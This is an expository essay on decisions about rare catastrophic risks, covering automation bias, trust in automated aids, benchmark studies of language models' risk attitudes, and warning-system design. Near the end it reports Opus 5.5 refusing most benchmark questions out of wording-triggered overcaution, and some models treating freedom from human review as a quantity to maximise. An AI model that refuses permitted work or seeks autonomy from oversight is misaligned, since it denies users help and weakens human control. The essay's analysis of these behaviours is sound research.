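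Lack of experience with failures probably matters more with real systems than in the laboratory, where Skitka's students saw their system fail several times in about an hour. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, operators of systems that fail once in 10 million hours tend to underestimate the chance of an error. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year for 40 years has less than a 1% chance of seeing such a system fail.

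Users can also lose the skill they would need to recognise a failure. Qadir and Mumtaz (2026), in *The Psychology of Learning from Machines*, cite a study in which students who practised with generative AI did better during practice, but then scored 17% worse on an exam without it than students who had never used it. The students knew they were working without the AI during the exam, whereas a user may not know that an adviser has failed.

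### Scans that are almost all normal

A system can be almost always right about normal cases and still miss many of the dangerous ones. Take the breast cancer test described earlier, which detects 80% of cancers and clears 90% of healthy women. Suppose it is an AI system, and 1% of the women screened have cancer. Among 10,000 women:

| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI flags the scan | 80 | 990 | 1,070 |
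| AI clears the scan | 20 | 8,910 | 8,930 |

When the AI clears a scan, it is right 99.8% of the time, yet it misses one cancer in five. A radiologist who double-checks the cleared scans will find at most one cancer in about every 450. If she reads 50 scans a day, she will find at most one cancer every nine working days, compared with one every two days if she read all the scans without the AI. She will also get little feedback if she misses one, because a cancer may take months or years to become apparent.

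This is hard even for someone who tries to stay alert. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites research in which people got worse at detecting rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watched. The radiologist may also know that the AI is usually right, which gives her another reason to look less closely.

Studies of medical AI find both benefits and automation bias. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. With an AI's help, their accuracy rose from 87.2% to 96.4%. The researchers attributed almost half of the remaining mistakes, a little under 2% of all readings, to automation bias. The AI therefore prevented far more mistakes than automation bias caused. But people usually have a knee scan because a doctor suspects an injury, so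 clinicians expect to find something, whereas in screening they expect to find nothing and the AI's result usually matches that expectation.

A system may also get worse gradually, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner that produces slightly different images. *Psychometric Characterization of Silent Reliability Degradation Detection* reanalyses a 2026 experiment in which people inspected smartphone screens for scratches with automated help. It measures how much reliability the automation must lose before there is a 50% chance that a person reports a failure. When failures are rare, even a large decline would be hard to notice. If a system's failure rate rose from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, someone who used it 20 times a day would still go 50 days between failures on average, and might not recognise all of them.

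### How trust falls and recovers

In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021) measured 75 adults' trust in an automated aid after each of its recommendations. Participants first saw a series of pictures. In each of 40 trials, they chose which of two pictures they had seen before, received the aid's recommendation, and chose again. They then learned whether their final answer was right and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right 70%, 80% or 90% of the time, depending on the group.

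| First answer | Recommendation | Final answer | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

A wrong recommendation lowered participants' trust roughly three times as much as a right one raised it. A rational person would also respond more strongly to mistakes, so this is not necessarily an overreaction. Suppose someone remembers 20 recommendations, 16 of them right. One more right recommendation raises the aid's accuracy from 80% to 81%, while a wrong one lowers it to 76%. The fall is four times the rise, a slightly larger ratio than the participants showed.

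Their response to outcomes is harder to defend. When participants had been right at first and the aid was wrong, their trust fell by 5.0 points if they switched to the wrong answer and by 3.7 if they kept the right one, although the aid had made the same kind of mistake in both cases. A manager with the same tendency might forgive a system for missing a dangerous fault if he happened to catch it himself. But the miss is equally good evidence that the system will miss the next fault, whether or not he caught this one.

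At these rates, about four right recommendations make up for a loss of 5 points. Yang's participants typically completed four trials in about a minute, while a manager who receives one recommendation a month would need four months. Final trust was higher when the aid was more accurate, averaging 57, 74 and 82 in the three groups.

An aid that is wrong at least one time in ten gives people many chances to adjust. Yang and colleagues also describe experiments with rarer failures. Lee and Moray had people run a simulated pasteurisation plant for 60 trials over three days, with a pump fault on trials 26 and 40. Trust rose slowly while the pump worked and fell sharply after each fault. Manzey and colleagues found a similar fall in trust when one or two failures interrupted about 20 successes.

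### Giving up after one mistake

Many F-16 fighters have a system that takes control when the plane is about to hit the ground, rolls the wings level and pulls up. According to Hobbs and Li, it has saved 13 pilots since 2014. They also cite a study of pilots' trust in such a system, in which one pilot said that pilots would probably switch it off if it made a single mistake.

Whether one mistake justifies giving up a system depends on the standard it has to meet and on what would replace it. If the manager's system fails for the first time after 1,000 clean cases, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate rises from about 0.3% to 0.47%. The system still meets his standard if he needed a rate below 1%. If he needed a rate of 1 in a million, the system almost certainly falls short, because a system that good would have only a 0.1% chance of failing at least once in 1,000 cases.

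But a system that falls short of the standard can still be better than the manager. If he would wrongly approve 1 job in 100 on his own, and the system would wrongly approve 1 in 1,000, going back to his own judgment makes an accident ten times as likely. He should stop using the system only if he has a better alternative, such as a different system or not starting the job.

People may make this comparison badly because they notice the system's mistakes more easily than their own. A manager is most likely to spot the system's mistake when he knows the right answer himself, so the mistake looks like proof that he is the better judge. Yang's participants lost slightly more trust in the aid when they had been right before it misled them than when they had also been wrong, though this difference could be due to chance. Dietvorst's participants lost more trust in an algorithm than in a person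 after the same mistake, perhaps because they expected the algorithm to be perfect. Hobbs and Li report that people generally start with this expectation and quickly lose trust after any mistake.

A manager who gives up the system may not learn from experience that this was a mistake either. If his own judgment has a failure rate of 1 in 100, he has a 37% chance of getting through the next 100 jobs without a failure, and may then conclude that he was right to stop using the system.

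## Language models as advisers on risky choices

The plant manager could also ask a chatbot whether the $1,000 precaution is worth buying. If he states the probability of the accident, the model only has to compare the cost with the expected loss and decide how much extra caution the size of the loss justifies. If he doesn't, the model has to estimate the probability too, and he can do little to check its estimate. Researchers have tested language models on both tasks, but the tests mostly use moderate odds, and the losses are points, tokens or imaginary money.

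### Gambles with stated odds

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave 20 language models and 360 people the same choices between pairs of gambles. They compared the answers with those of a hypothetical chooser who always takes the higher expected payoff. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through mathematical problems step by step, chose much like this hypothetical chooser, with correlations from 0.86 to 1 for GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Conversational models, such as GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, had correlations below 0.5. They also changed their choices when the researchers swapped the order of the options or described gains as losses. These changes hardly affected the reasoning models. No leading model chose much like the human participants.

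Some of the problems gave no probabilities, only a list of 20 or 100 past outcomes, such as 15 payments of $100 and 5 of nothing. On these problems, the conversational models' choices moved much further from expected value, while those of the leading reasoning models moved less. A manager who pastes in an accident log may therefore get worse advice than one who states the odds. If accidents are rare, the log will probably contain none, which could mislead even a model that calculates perfectly.

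Newer models seem to follow expected value more closely. Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors*, asked models to choose between a 50% chance of 20 tokens and various sure amounts. GPT-4.1 treated the gamble as worth 7.6 tokens, GPT-5.1 as worth 9.3 and GPT-5.6 as worth 9.5. Because the sure amounts were whole numbers of tokens, 9.5 is about as close to the gamble's expected value of 10 as the test could measure. Studies that found GPT-4-era models cautious are therefore a poor guide to newer models.

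*The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (Marks and Vollberg, 2026) reports much the same result for coin-flip gambles for up to £12. Five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, took the gamble at least 94% of the time when it had a higher expected value than the sure option and at most 10% of the time when it had a lower one. When the expected values were equal, most models preferred the sure option. But when the models rated how single outcomes would feel, nearly all of them rated gains as more intense than equal losses. Gemini 3 Flash rated large gains at the top of the scale and large losses only halfway to the bottom. This asymmetry mostly disappeared when the models had to choose, so a user who asks how bad a loss would feel may get a different impression from one who asks what to do.

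### When the story changes the advice

Payne (2025), in *An Analysis of AI Decision Under Risk*, presented the same odds in six stories. In each, a model could take a sure result, a 50% chance of twice as much, or a 25% chance of four times as much, so all three options had the same expected value. One version of each story emphasised gains and the other losses. Payne tested GPT-4o, o3, Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Claude Sonnet 4 with and without extended reasoning. Newer models have since superseded all four.

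| Story | Chose the safest option, gains version | Chose the safest option, losses version |
|---|---|---|
| Championship game | 89% | 8% |
| Border dispute | 68% | 25% |
| Business merger | 62% | 66% |
| Trade route | 82% | 88% |
| Career change | 42% | 87% |

In the game and the border dispute, the models took more risk when they faced losses, as prospect theory predicts for people. In the career story they took less risk when they faced losses, and in the merger and trade stories the wording made little difference overall. The effects disappeared when GPT-4o and o3 were given the same choices as plain math problems. The story still affected models that calculated the expected value.

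Some of the stories changed the situation as well as the framing, so not all of this is a framing effect in the strict sense. In the gains version of the championship story, the game is tied with two minutes left. In the losses version, the team is 15 points behind. A coach whose team is tied has good reason to play safe, while one whose team is 15 points behind will almost certainly lose unless he gambles. The models may have been giving sensible advice about winning, although the payoffs were given only in points.

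The newer models that Mikaelson and colleagues tested were less affected by stories. They gave nine models 13 realistic scenarios, again with even odds. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash chose almost exactly as they would have with numbers alone in every scenario except one about a pension fund for teachers. Claude Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six scenarios.

The pension case offered a choice between a sure annual return and a gamble with equal chances of returning 12% or 2%. In one answer, Opus 5 calculated that the gamble had the higher expected return, but recommended the sure return because a shortfall would hurt retired teachers who could not recover from it. Such a reason can justify departing from expected value. A model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice, but users can at least judge whether that reason applies to them.

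Older models could also calculate expected value, but they more often rejected the result because of details in the scenario. Newer models more often ignore those details. Among answers that followed expected value, the share that never engaged with the scenario rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This makes the advice more predictable, but few pensioners would want a model to treat their pension the same way it treats tokens.

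### Aversion to variance

Some models favor less variable outcomes even when the choice isn't presented as part of a story. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between investments described by an expected return and a standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around the average. All twelve gave up some expected return for a smaller spread, by amounts that differed between developers. They reliably rejected investments that were worse in both respects. Reordering the options, or adding a third that nobody should choose, changed how strongly the models preferred one investment to another, but it changed the choice itself only when two options were nearly equal. The models had to reply with a single letter, so the results describe quick answers better than reasoned ones.

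Avoiding variable outcomes is a poor substitute for avoiding catastrophic ones. A coin flip to win or lose $100 has a standard deviation of $100, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $10,000 has almost exactly the same standard deviation. An adviser that considered only the average and standard deviation would treat the two gambles as nearly equivalent, although only the second could ruin someone.

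### Larger stakes

Mikaelson and colleagues also varied the average value of a gamble that had equal chances of paying half or one and a half times that average. At an average of $10 million, for example, it paid either $5 million or $15 million. The table shows roughly what sure amount each model treated as equally good, with a human benchmark added.

| | Average payoff $10 | Average payoff $10 million |
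|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $10.00 | $9.2 million |
| Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash | $9.50 | $8.5 million |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $9.00 | $7.6 million |
| Person with $100,000 and logarithmic utility | $10.00 | $8.7 million |

Mikaelson and colleagues treat this growing caution as a form of inconsistency, since a trial with a small sum would not predict how a model handles a large one. The caution does make models harder to test, but someone with ordinary savings should also become more cautious as the stakes grow, because the first $5 million would change her life more than the next $10 million. The two smaller models in the test, Qwen3 8B and Llama 4 Maverick, stayed close to expected value at every stake size. At $10 million they would have been worse advisers to her, because they would have recommended the coin flip over a sure $9 million.

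### Whether a model has a risk attitude of its own

If models had stable attitudes to risk, a user could learn that a particular model is cautious and allow for it. Sun, Min and colleagues (2026), in *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes*, tested six models and 100 people on steering a drone, sorting emergency patients and investing money. In each task, the model rated how dangerous the situation looked, then picked an action on a five-step scale from cautious to bold. This distinguishes a model that misjudges the danger from one that rates it accurately but still chooses a risky action.

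Five of the six models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-Max) kept the same order from most to least cautious in all three tasks. Grok 4 was the least cautious in the drone task and the most cautious in the other two. The perfect agreement therefore depends on excluding Grok 4. With all six models, the order in the drone task was only weakly related to the order in either of the others. A buyer who tested Grok 4 only on the drone task would have wrongly expected it to be incautious in triage.

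The models also covered a narrower range of attitudes to risk than the people did. Someone who consults several models may therefore get less varied advice about how much risk to accept than they would from the same number of friends.

### Unlikely events

Only some of the tests bear on how language models weight small probabilities. In *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), language models and people saw ten red and blue boxes, one of which hid a coin. They guessed the colour of that box and decided how much to bet. The split between the two colours ranged from 6:4 to 9:1. Li and colleagues fitted a mathematical model to the choices and concluded that all five language models overestimated the chance of likely events and underestimated the chance of unlikely ones more than people did. The five were GPT-4o,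 o4-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all since superseded.

An adviser with this tendency would reject precautions that are worth their cost. But the finding may partly reflect how the models bet. They almost always picked the more common colour, which is the right choice at any split, but changed their bets little as the odds improved. O4-mini and DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90% at every split. If bets pay even money, someone maximising the expected logarithm of her wealth would stake 20% of it at 6:4 and 80% at 9:1. The human participants came closer to that pattern, raising their bets sharply as the odds improved.

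By contrast, Ge and colleagues found that for gambles with stated odds, most of the leading models gave small probabilities slightly too much weight, about as much as people did. These estimates are also shaky. The fitted formula reproduced the choices of GPT-5.1 and the open model Olmo-3-7B-Think almost perfectly, yet it implied that GPT-5.1 overweighted small probabilities and Olmo underweighted them. The study used only three basic pairs of gambles, which is probably too few to estimate probability weights reliably.

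The least likely event had a probability of 1 in 10 in Li's task, 1 in 4 in Payne's stories and 1 in 2 in Mikaelson's gambles. The manager's threshold is 1 in 10,000. A model that can multiply should be able to do the calculation if he states the probability, but these experiments don't show whether it would base its advice on the result or treat the risk as negligible.

### When the model has to supply the probability

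*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* shows how much harder the choice becomes when a model has to judge its own uncertainty. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro first faced a pure gamble with four boxes, one holding a prize. Under one scoring rule, opening the prize box earned 1 point, opening an empty one lost 8, and declining scored 0. Opening a box at random loses 5.75 points on average, and the models declined at least 97% of the time.

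The models then answered difficult multiple-choice science questions under similar rules. In one version, a correct answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could only lower the score. The models still answered between 58% and 94% of the questions. The researchers read 100 responses from each task and found expected-value reasoning in 95 from the gamble but only 4 from the exam. The models could do the calculation, but they rarely used it when they also had to solve a problem and estimate how likely they were to be right.

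When the researchers asked for the answer, the confidence and the decision in three separate steps, the average score on the science questions with the 8-point penalty rose from −3.47 to −1.31. That is a large improvement, but declining every question would have scored higher, at zero. The two reasoning models they tried, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also needed the separate steps.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, raised the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100 times the reward for a right one. If the penalty is λ times the reward, answering pays only when the chance of being right is at least:

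λ / (1 + λ)

At a penalty of 10, the threshold is 91%, and at 100 it is 99%. Ten models, including Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3.2, declined to answer barely more often as the penalty rose. On a very hard exam with penalties of 10 or more, GPT-5-mini stated an average confidence of 67%, but its decisions matched its stated confidence only about a quarter of the time. Telling models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

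When Wang and colleagues themselves applied the formula to each model's stated confidence, all ten scores on this exam improved but stayed below zero. This corrected for the penalty the models had not accounted for, but the scores still suffered because the models had overstated their chance of being right.

Other evidence suggests that models use their confidence to some extent. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence predicted which questions four models declined to answer. Both results can hold, because a model may decline the questions it is least sure of without declining more of them when mistakes have worse consequences. For advice about catastrophes, the ability to adjust to the consequences matters more.

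Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, offered models a series of programming contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model would succeed at half of them. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates of their chances of success, but every model overestimated those chances. After nine contracts, some had learned to accept fewer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet soon accepted about half, while GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many and earned almost nothing. The stakes never changed, so the experiment doesn't contradict Wang's finding that models ignore a rising penalty.

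In all of these tests, the model judged its own chance of success, whereas the manager needs the chance of an accident at his plant. A model might be better or worse at estimating that. But the same weakness would lead to bad advice even if the model's arithmetic were correct. If the true probability is 1 in 2,000 and the model estimates 1 in 20,000, it will calculate an expected loss of $500 instead of $5,000. It will then advise him to keep his $1,000, and its explanation will look as sound as a correct one.

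A user can at least check whether a model's advice is consistent with its own probability estimate. *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers* (2026) uses prompts that give the cost of protection and the loss it covers, then ask for both a probability and a decision to buy or go uninsured. If protection costs $1,000 and covers a $10 million loss, a model that estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance of that loss and still goes uninsured has made a decision inconsistent with its estimate by the standard of expected value, whatever the true probability is. The prompts also present the choice as an intervention or a bet, which can reveal whether the wording changes the answer.

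### Near-agreement on existential risk

A person who distrusts one chatbot's estimate may learn little by asking another, as Kauk (2026) shows in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. In November 2026 he asked 241 models from 33 developers for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. He compared their answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers to the same question in an earlier survey.

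| | Models | AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Median | 10% | 5% |
| Mean | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| Middle 90% of answers | 3.5% to 15.8% | 0% to 70% |

A user who consulted five models would probably get five answers near 10% and might conclude that the question is nearly settled, even though the researchers disagree widely. The models' answers are probably not independent. Kauk points out that the models' training data may include the published surveys, and 18% of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts, researchers or forecasters. Developers' training choices may also have made the answers more similar.

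The value of extra opinions depends on whether the advisers make the same mistakes. Suppose ten advisers have errors of the same typical size. Averaging their estimates cuts the typical error by 68% if their errors are independent, but by only 9% if the errors have a correlation of 0.8. The correlation between real models' errors on this question is unknown, because nobody knows the right answer.

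Agreement among the models doesn't show that they are wrong, either. More expensive models, which tend to be more capable, gave higher estimates, from about 7% for the cheapest to 13% for the most expensive. Kauk suggests that models might come to base such estimates partly on knowledge of their own abilities, though his data can't establish this. Longer reasoning barely changed the estimates but widened the models' stated uncertainty ranges, mostly upwards.

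A second model is still useful for catching arithmetic errors and revealing disagreement. If the two models give opposite advice about buying the precaution, the manager learns that the answer depends on an assumption he should look for. If they give the same probability, but both might have taken it from the same web page, he learns much less than he would from an engineer who has inspected the valve.

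### Personal questions and pressure

People who ask a chatbot about a serious personal risk often leave out the most important facts. Suppose a user asks whether to pay $1,000 to remove a 0.5% chance of losing $99,000. The protection is worth buying if the loss would take nearly everything she has, but not if she has $10 million. A model that doesn't ask about her savings would give the same advice in both cases, and it would be wrong in one of them.

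When models don't know a user's attitude to risk, they seem to make different assumptions about it. In Mikaelson and colleagues' token gamble, which had an expected value of 10, Kimi K3 treated the gamble as worth 9.6 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.8 when it chose for a person. The corresponding values for Opus 5 were 9.1 and 8.0. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 did not value the gamble lower when choosing for a person. A user who switches chatbots may therefore move from one that assumes she is cautious to one that assumes she isn't, without either having asked her.

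A user may also argue with the model's answer. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested how earlier statements in a conversation affect whether models decline to answer. When the evidence was neutral, a user who insisted on a claim raised the rate of declining by 41 percentage points for gpt-oss and 21 points for Qwen3.5, but hardly changed it for Gemma. A confident earlier statement from the assistant had the opposite effect, lowering Gemma's rate by 32 points.

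The first result may not show resistance to pressure, because the insistent user also asked the model to confirm the claim, and a model that can't confirm something may simply say so. The second is more worrying for a long conversation about a decision such as whether to have an operation, because a chatbot that has given a confident answer may be less likely to say later that the evidence doesn't settle the matter. The study tested factual questions, so the effect on personal advice could be smaller or larger. Asking again in a new conversation takes almost no effort and removes the earlier answer from the model's context.

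### A model's own actions and its advice

Developers publish rules of conduct for their models in documents such as Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec. For irreversible or catastrophic outcomes, the rules on what a model may do itself should differ from those on what it may advise.

A model that controls the plant's valves can usually pause for the manager's approval before it does something irreversible. The delay does little harm in most cases, so a strict rule of caution makes sense even when the model's own calculation favours acting, especially since models tend to overestimate their chance of success. A model that advises the manager has no such safe option. If it gives no answer, he still has to decide, and the accident is just as likely. If it always recommends the less drastic step, its advice will sometimes lead him to decide against a shutdown that would have saved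 lives.

Opus 5 was most cautious in scenarios about its own standing. One offered it a choice between a guaranteed right to make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review and a gamble with equal chances of 80 or 10. In one answer it chose the 14, although the gamble averaged 45, and argued that oversight catches errors it might not notice itself. GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash treated autonomy as a quantity to maximise in the same scenario. Many people would prefer Opus 5's answer from a system that acts on its own, but they may not want the same reluctance to gamble in advice about their savings.

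Opus 5 refused none of its 17,750 questions, but its successor, Opus 5.5, refused so many that Mikaelson and colleagues left it out of their main analysis. Opus 5.5 refused 69% of the time when choosing tokens for a person. On the autonomy question, it refused 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% of the time when the sure option did. The order of the options doesn't change how dangerous the choice is, so these refusals were probably misplaced caution triggered by wording.

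Developers can also set a model's attitude to risk directly. Buchanan and Foster retrained an open model to match several chosen levels of risk aversion, and its choices followed the targets closely. A company could set the level to suit its customers or itself. A user who sees only the recommendation can't tell which level the company chose, just as someone who sees only a volcano warning can't tell what value officials put on a life.

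### Errors that outlast the adviser

People may keep making a flawed adviser's mistakes after they stop using it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with an imaginary disease. Participants learned to diagnose it from pictures of tissue by judging whether dark or light cells were more common. In the first experiment, 169 students classified 60 pictures, and about half of the students received recommendations from a supposed AI. The AI was right on 50 pictures and wrong on the other ten, in which 40% of the cells were one colour and 60% the other.

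Students with the AI misclassified 2.2 of those ten pictures on average, compared with 0.7 for students without it. They had passed a practice test on the rule, and the evidence against the AI was on the screen. Most students still resisted the majority of the bad advice, but those who rated the AI as more accurate tended to repeat more of its mistakes.

In the second experiment, people classified 60 pictures with or without the AI, then 25 more on their own. Those who had used the AI kept making its errors without it. They had picked up a particular mistake from the system, rather than becoming less accurate in general, as would happen if they had lost a skill through lack of practice.

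The task had no rare events or real patients, and the participants worked alone only briefly afterwards, so the experiment can't show how long an inherited error lasts. A manager who adopts a chatbot's estimate of a rare accident might keep it much longer. The students could have corrected themselves by looking carefully at the next picture, but the manager will probably see no accident in the next hundred months whether the true probability is 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 20,000. If he asks a colleague who has used the same chatbot for years, the colleague may make the same error.

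## Designing decision aids for rare catastrophes

The company that builds a plant manager's warning system decides what the screen displays, how high the risk must be before a warning appears, and how much work it takes to overrule the advice. Researchers have tested many of these choices, but almost always with events far more common than real disasters.

### A recommendation with a probability

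In LeClerc's earlier experiments with icy roads, showing students the probability of frost improved their decisions overall but made them salt less often when that probability was just above the threshold for salting. A recommendation without probabilities hardly changed the average cost but reduced errors near the threshold in one experiment. LeClerc therefore tested the two together with 178 students and analysed the data from 170 of them.

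| Forecast | Expected cost per night | Left roads unsalted at 17–23% | Salted needlessly at 10–16% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature only | $1,121 | 55% | 27% |
| With recommendation and percentage | $1,034 | 60% | 17% |
| With recommendation and frequency | $1,054 | 51% | 13% |

Both combinations significantly improved decisions, but neither significantly changed how often students failed to act just above the threshold. LeClerc concludes that combining the formats keeps the advantages of both. For failures to act, the recommendation may at most have offset some of the harm done by the probability, and even that is uncertain because no group in this experiment saw either one alone. Salting every night, at $1,000, would still have cost less than any group's decisions.

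### A probability that discouraged precautions

LeClerc then added unusually cold weather to the game. This time 294 students managed the roads for 60 nights, and he analysed the results of 286 students. Regular salt cost $1,000 and prevented the usual $6,000 penalty for frost. Special salt cost $2,000 and also prevented a $12,000 penalty if the temperature fell to 0°F (−18°C) or below. On one night, the chance of such cold rose to 10%, 17%, 24% or 31%, depending on the group.

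All students saw the expected low for that night, from 6°F at the lowest risk to 2°F at the highest. Some also saw the probability of extreme cold, and others saw an odds ratio comparing the odds of extreme cold that night with the odds on a typical winter night. The last three columns give the share of students who used special salt.

| Chance of extreme cold | Odds compared with a typical night | Temperature only | With probability | With odds ratio |
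|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 times | 28% | 15% | 41% |
| 17% | 6 times | 38% | 17% | 65% |
| 24% | 9.5 times | 74% | 18% | 91% |
| 31% | 13.5 times | 83% | 29% | 91% |

At the highest risk, adding the probability of extreme cold to the temperature cut the share of students who took the precaution from 83% to 29%. Each percentage comes from only about 24 students making one decision, but a gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps students who saw only the temperature thought 2°F was dangerously close to 0°F, while those who also saw the 31% probability concluded that the extreme cold probably wouldn't come.

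On the other nights, students given probabilities made the best decisions, with an expected cost of $1,156 a night, compared with $1,207 for temperature alone and $1,237 for odds ratios. A company that tested its display only on ordinary nights would therefore choose the format that did worst on the dangerous night. Joslyn (2021), in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions*, reports that numerical probabilities generally help people tell when to act, but that the format has to suit the decision.

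The odds ratio led 41% of students to choose special salt at a 10% risk, which was slightly better than choosing regular salt on the night LeClerc analysed. The forecast low was 6°F, so frost was practically certain and the manager needed at least regular salt. Special salt cost only $1,000 more, so it was justified at any risk above about 8%. At a 10% risk, its expected cost was $2,000, compared with $2,200 for regular salt. LeClerc considers special salt unjustified at that risk because $2,000 / $12,000 gives a threshold of 17%, which would mean the 41% wasted money. However, no group that night faced a risk low enough to make special salt clearly wasteful.

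### Informing or manipulating

LeClerc has reason to worry that odds ratios make people too cautious, since he cites medical research that found this. In his example, an estimated 1.25% of smokers get lung cancer, compared with 0.22% of non-smokers. A doctor can truthfully call the risk of smoking "about 1%" or "almost six times higher", and the second will alarm more patients. He recommends odds ratios only for people who are trying to persuade.

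To judge whether a format informs people, it's more useful to measure whether they respond to differences in risk than to count how many act. As the chance of extreme cold rose from 10% to 31%, the use of special salt rose by 55 percentage points with temperature alone, 50 with the odds ratio, and only 14 with the probability. The odds ratio made students more cautious at every level, but they still distinguished larger risks from smaller ones, whereas students who saw the probability, which seems the most neutral format, hardly distinguished them.

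However, an odds ratio leaves out the absolute risk, which the user needs to decide whether to act. The manager's $1,000 precaution, for example, is worth its cost only if the risk is at least 1 in 10,000. A rise in risk from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100,000 and a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100 are both about a hundredfold, but only the second justifies the precaution. A designer who displays just "100 times the usual risk" will get people to act in both cases. In the first case, that is manipulation, because the designer has left out the figure that would change their minds.

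The system could instead compare the risk with the threshold, for example "1 in 1,000, which is ten times the level at which this precaution is worth taking". This may sound as urgent as an odds ratio, but the multiple is above one only when the precaution has the better expected value. Someone who disagrees with the assumed cost or loss can also see what to change. LeClerc never displayed a probability and its threshold together, so his experiments can't show whether this would work.

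### Where to set the threshold

Ardid and colleagues measure the value of an eruption warning system as the fraction of avoidable losses that it saves. Suppose the system misses a fraction m of eruptions and gives b false alarms per eruption. If each false alarm costs C and each missed eruption costs L, then:

value = 1 − m − b × (C / L)

A perfect system has a value of 1, and a system with a value below 0 is worse than never acting. Lowering the threshold catches more eruptions but causes more false alarms. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system misses 10% of eruptions and gives 40 false alarms per eruption at a low threshold, but misses 40% and gives 5 false alarms per eruption at a high one.

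| Cost-loss ratio | Value at the low threshold | Value at the high threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | −1.10 | 0.35 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.60 |

The high threshold is better if the possible loss is less than about 117 times the cost of a false alarm. For larger losses, the low threshold is better, and its false alarms soon have little effect on the result as the loss grows. This is why Ardid and colleagues put catching eruptions ahead of overall accuracy.

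Officials can find the best warning threshold only in hindsight. At Whakaari it was 0.89 for the model built for that volcano, but above 0.9 missed eruptions began to dominate the costs. An official who aimed for the best value and set the threshold slightly too high would have lost much of the benefit. Ardid and colleagues recommend starting at about 0.65 to 0.70, where the system has positive value under a wide range of cost assumptions, and adjusting as evidence accumulates. But lower thresholds can reduce the savings. At 0.6, the simulated warnings at Whakaari cut losses by 36%, less than the best threshold would have.

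The study's labels could mislead an official. It calls a threshold of 0.90 "risk-averse" and one of 0.30 "risk-seeking". Those labels make sense if the risk is an unnecessary closure, but the higher threshold is more dangerous for visitors because it produces fewer warnings.

### Who sets the threshold

Closures at Whakaari would cost tour operators money but mainly protect visitors and staff, so the operators have a reason to want a high threshold for closure. Ardid and colleagues warn of lobbying against precautions and suggest calculating the costs and benefits separately for each group, so that everyone can see who pays. They present the results as material for public deliberation, not as a rule for making the decision.

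This is a good argument against leaving the threshold to whoever pays for the precautions. Forecasters shouldn't set it alone either, since they may give too few warnings for fear of embarrassment. A public body that answers to both groups could set it and publish the value of life and the closure costs it used. Another approach, used by earthquake warning agencies, is to decide how many misses are tolerable and accept the resulting false alarms.

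Delaying the end of a warning can make it switch on and off less often without changing the threshold. Ardid and colleagues simulated warnings that began when the model's score passed 0.7 and ended only after it had stayed lower for five days. Between 2015 and 2020, this put Whakaari under warning on 118 of 1,645 days (7.2%), including the period before the fatal eruption. The delay keeps the island closed for some days after the score has fallen, but visitors and operators face fewer sudden changes.

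They also suggest describing a warning as a period of higher risk, as fire-danger ratings do, so that a quiet week doesn't look like a failed prediction. The simulation assumed that people would obey the warnings, so it can't show whether either change would improve compliance.

### Advising only when it seems likely to help

A system could also withhold advice when the user is likely to do well without it. Noti and Chen (2022), in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers*, tested this with 1,096 online workers. The workers estimated the risk that each of 50 criminal defendants would commit a crime or miss their court date if released before trial. One group made their own estimates and then always saw an algorithm's. For another group, a second model predicted whether the algorithm's estimate would be more accurate than the person's and showed the advice only if so, in 37% of cases.

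| | No advice | Advice every time | Selective advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score (maximum 1) | 0.719 | 0.770 | 0.781 |
| Adopted the advice exactly when it differed from their own estimate | – | 31% | 74% |
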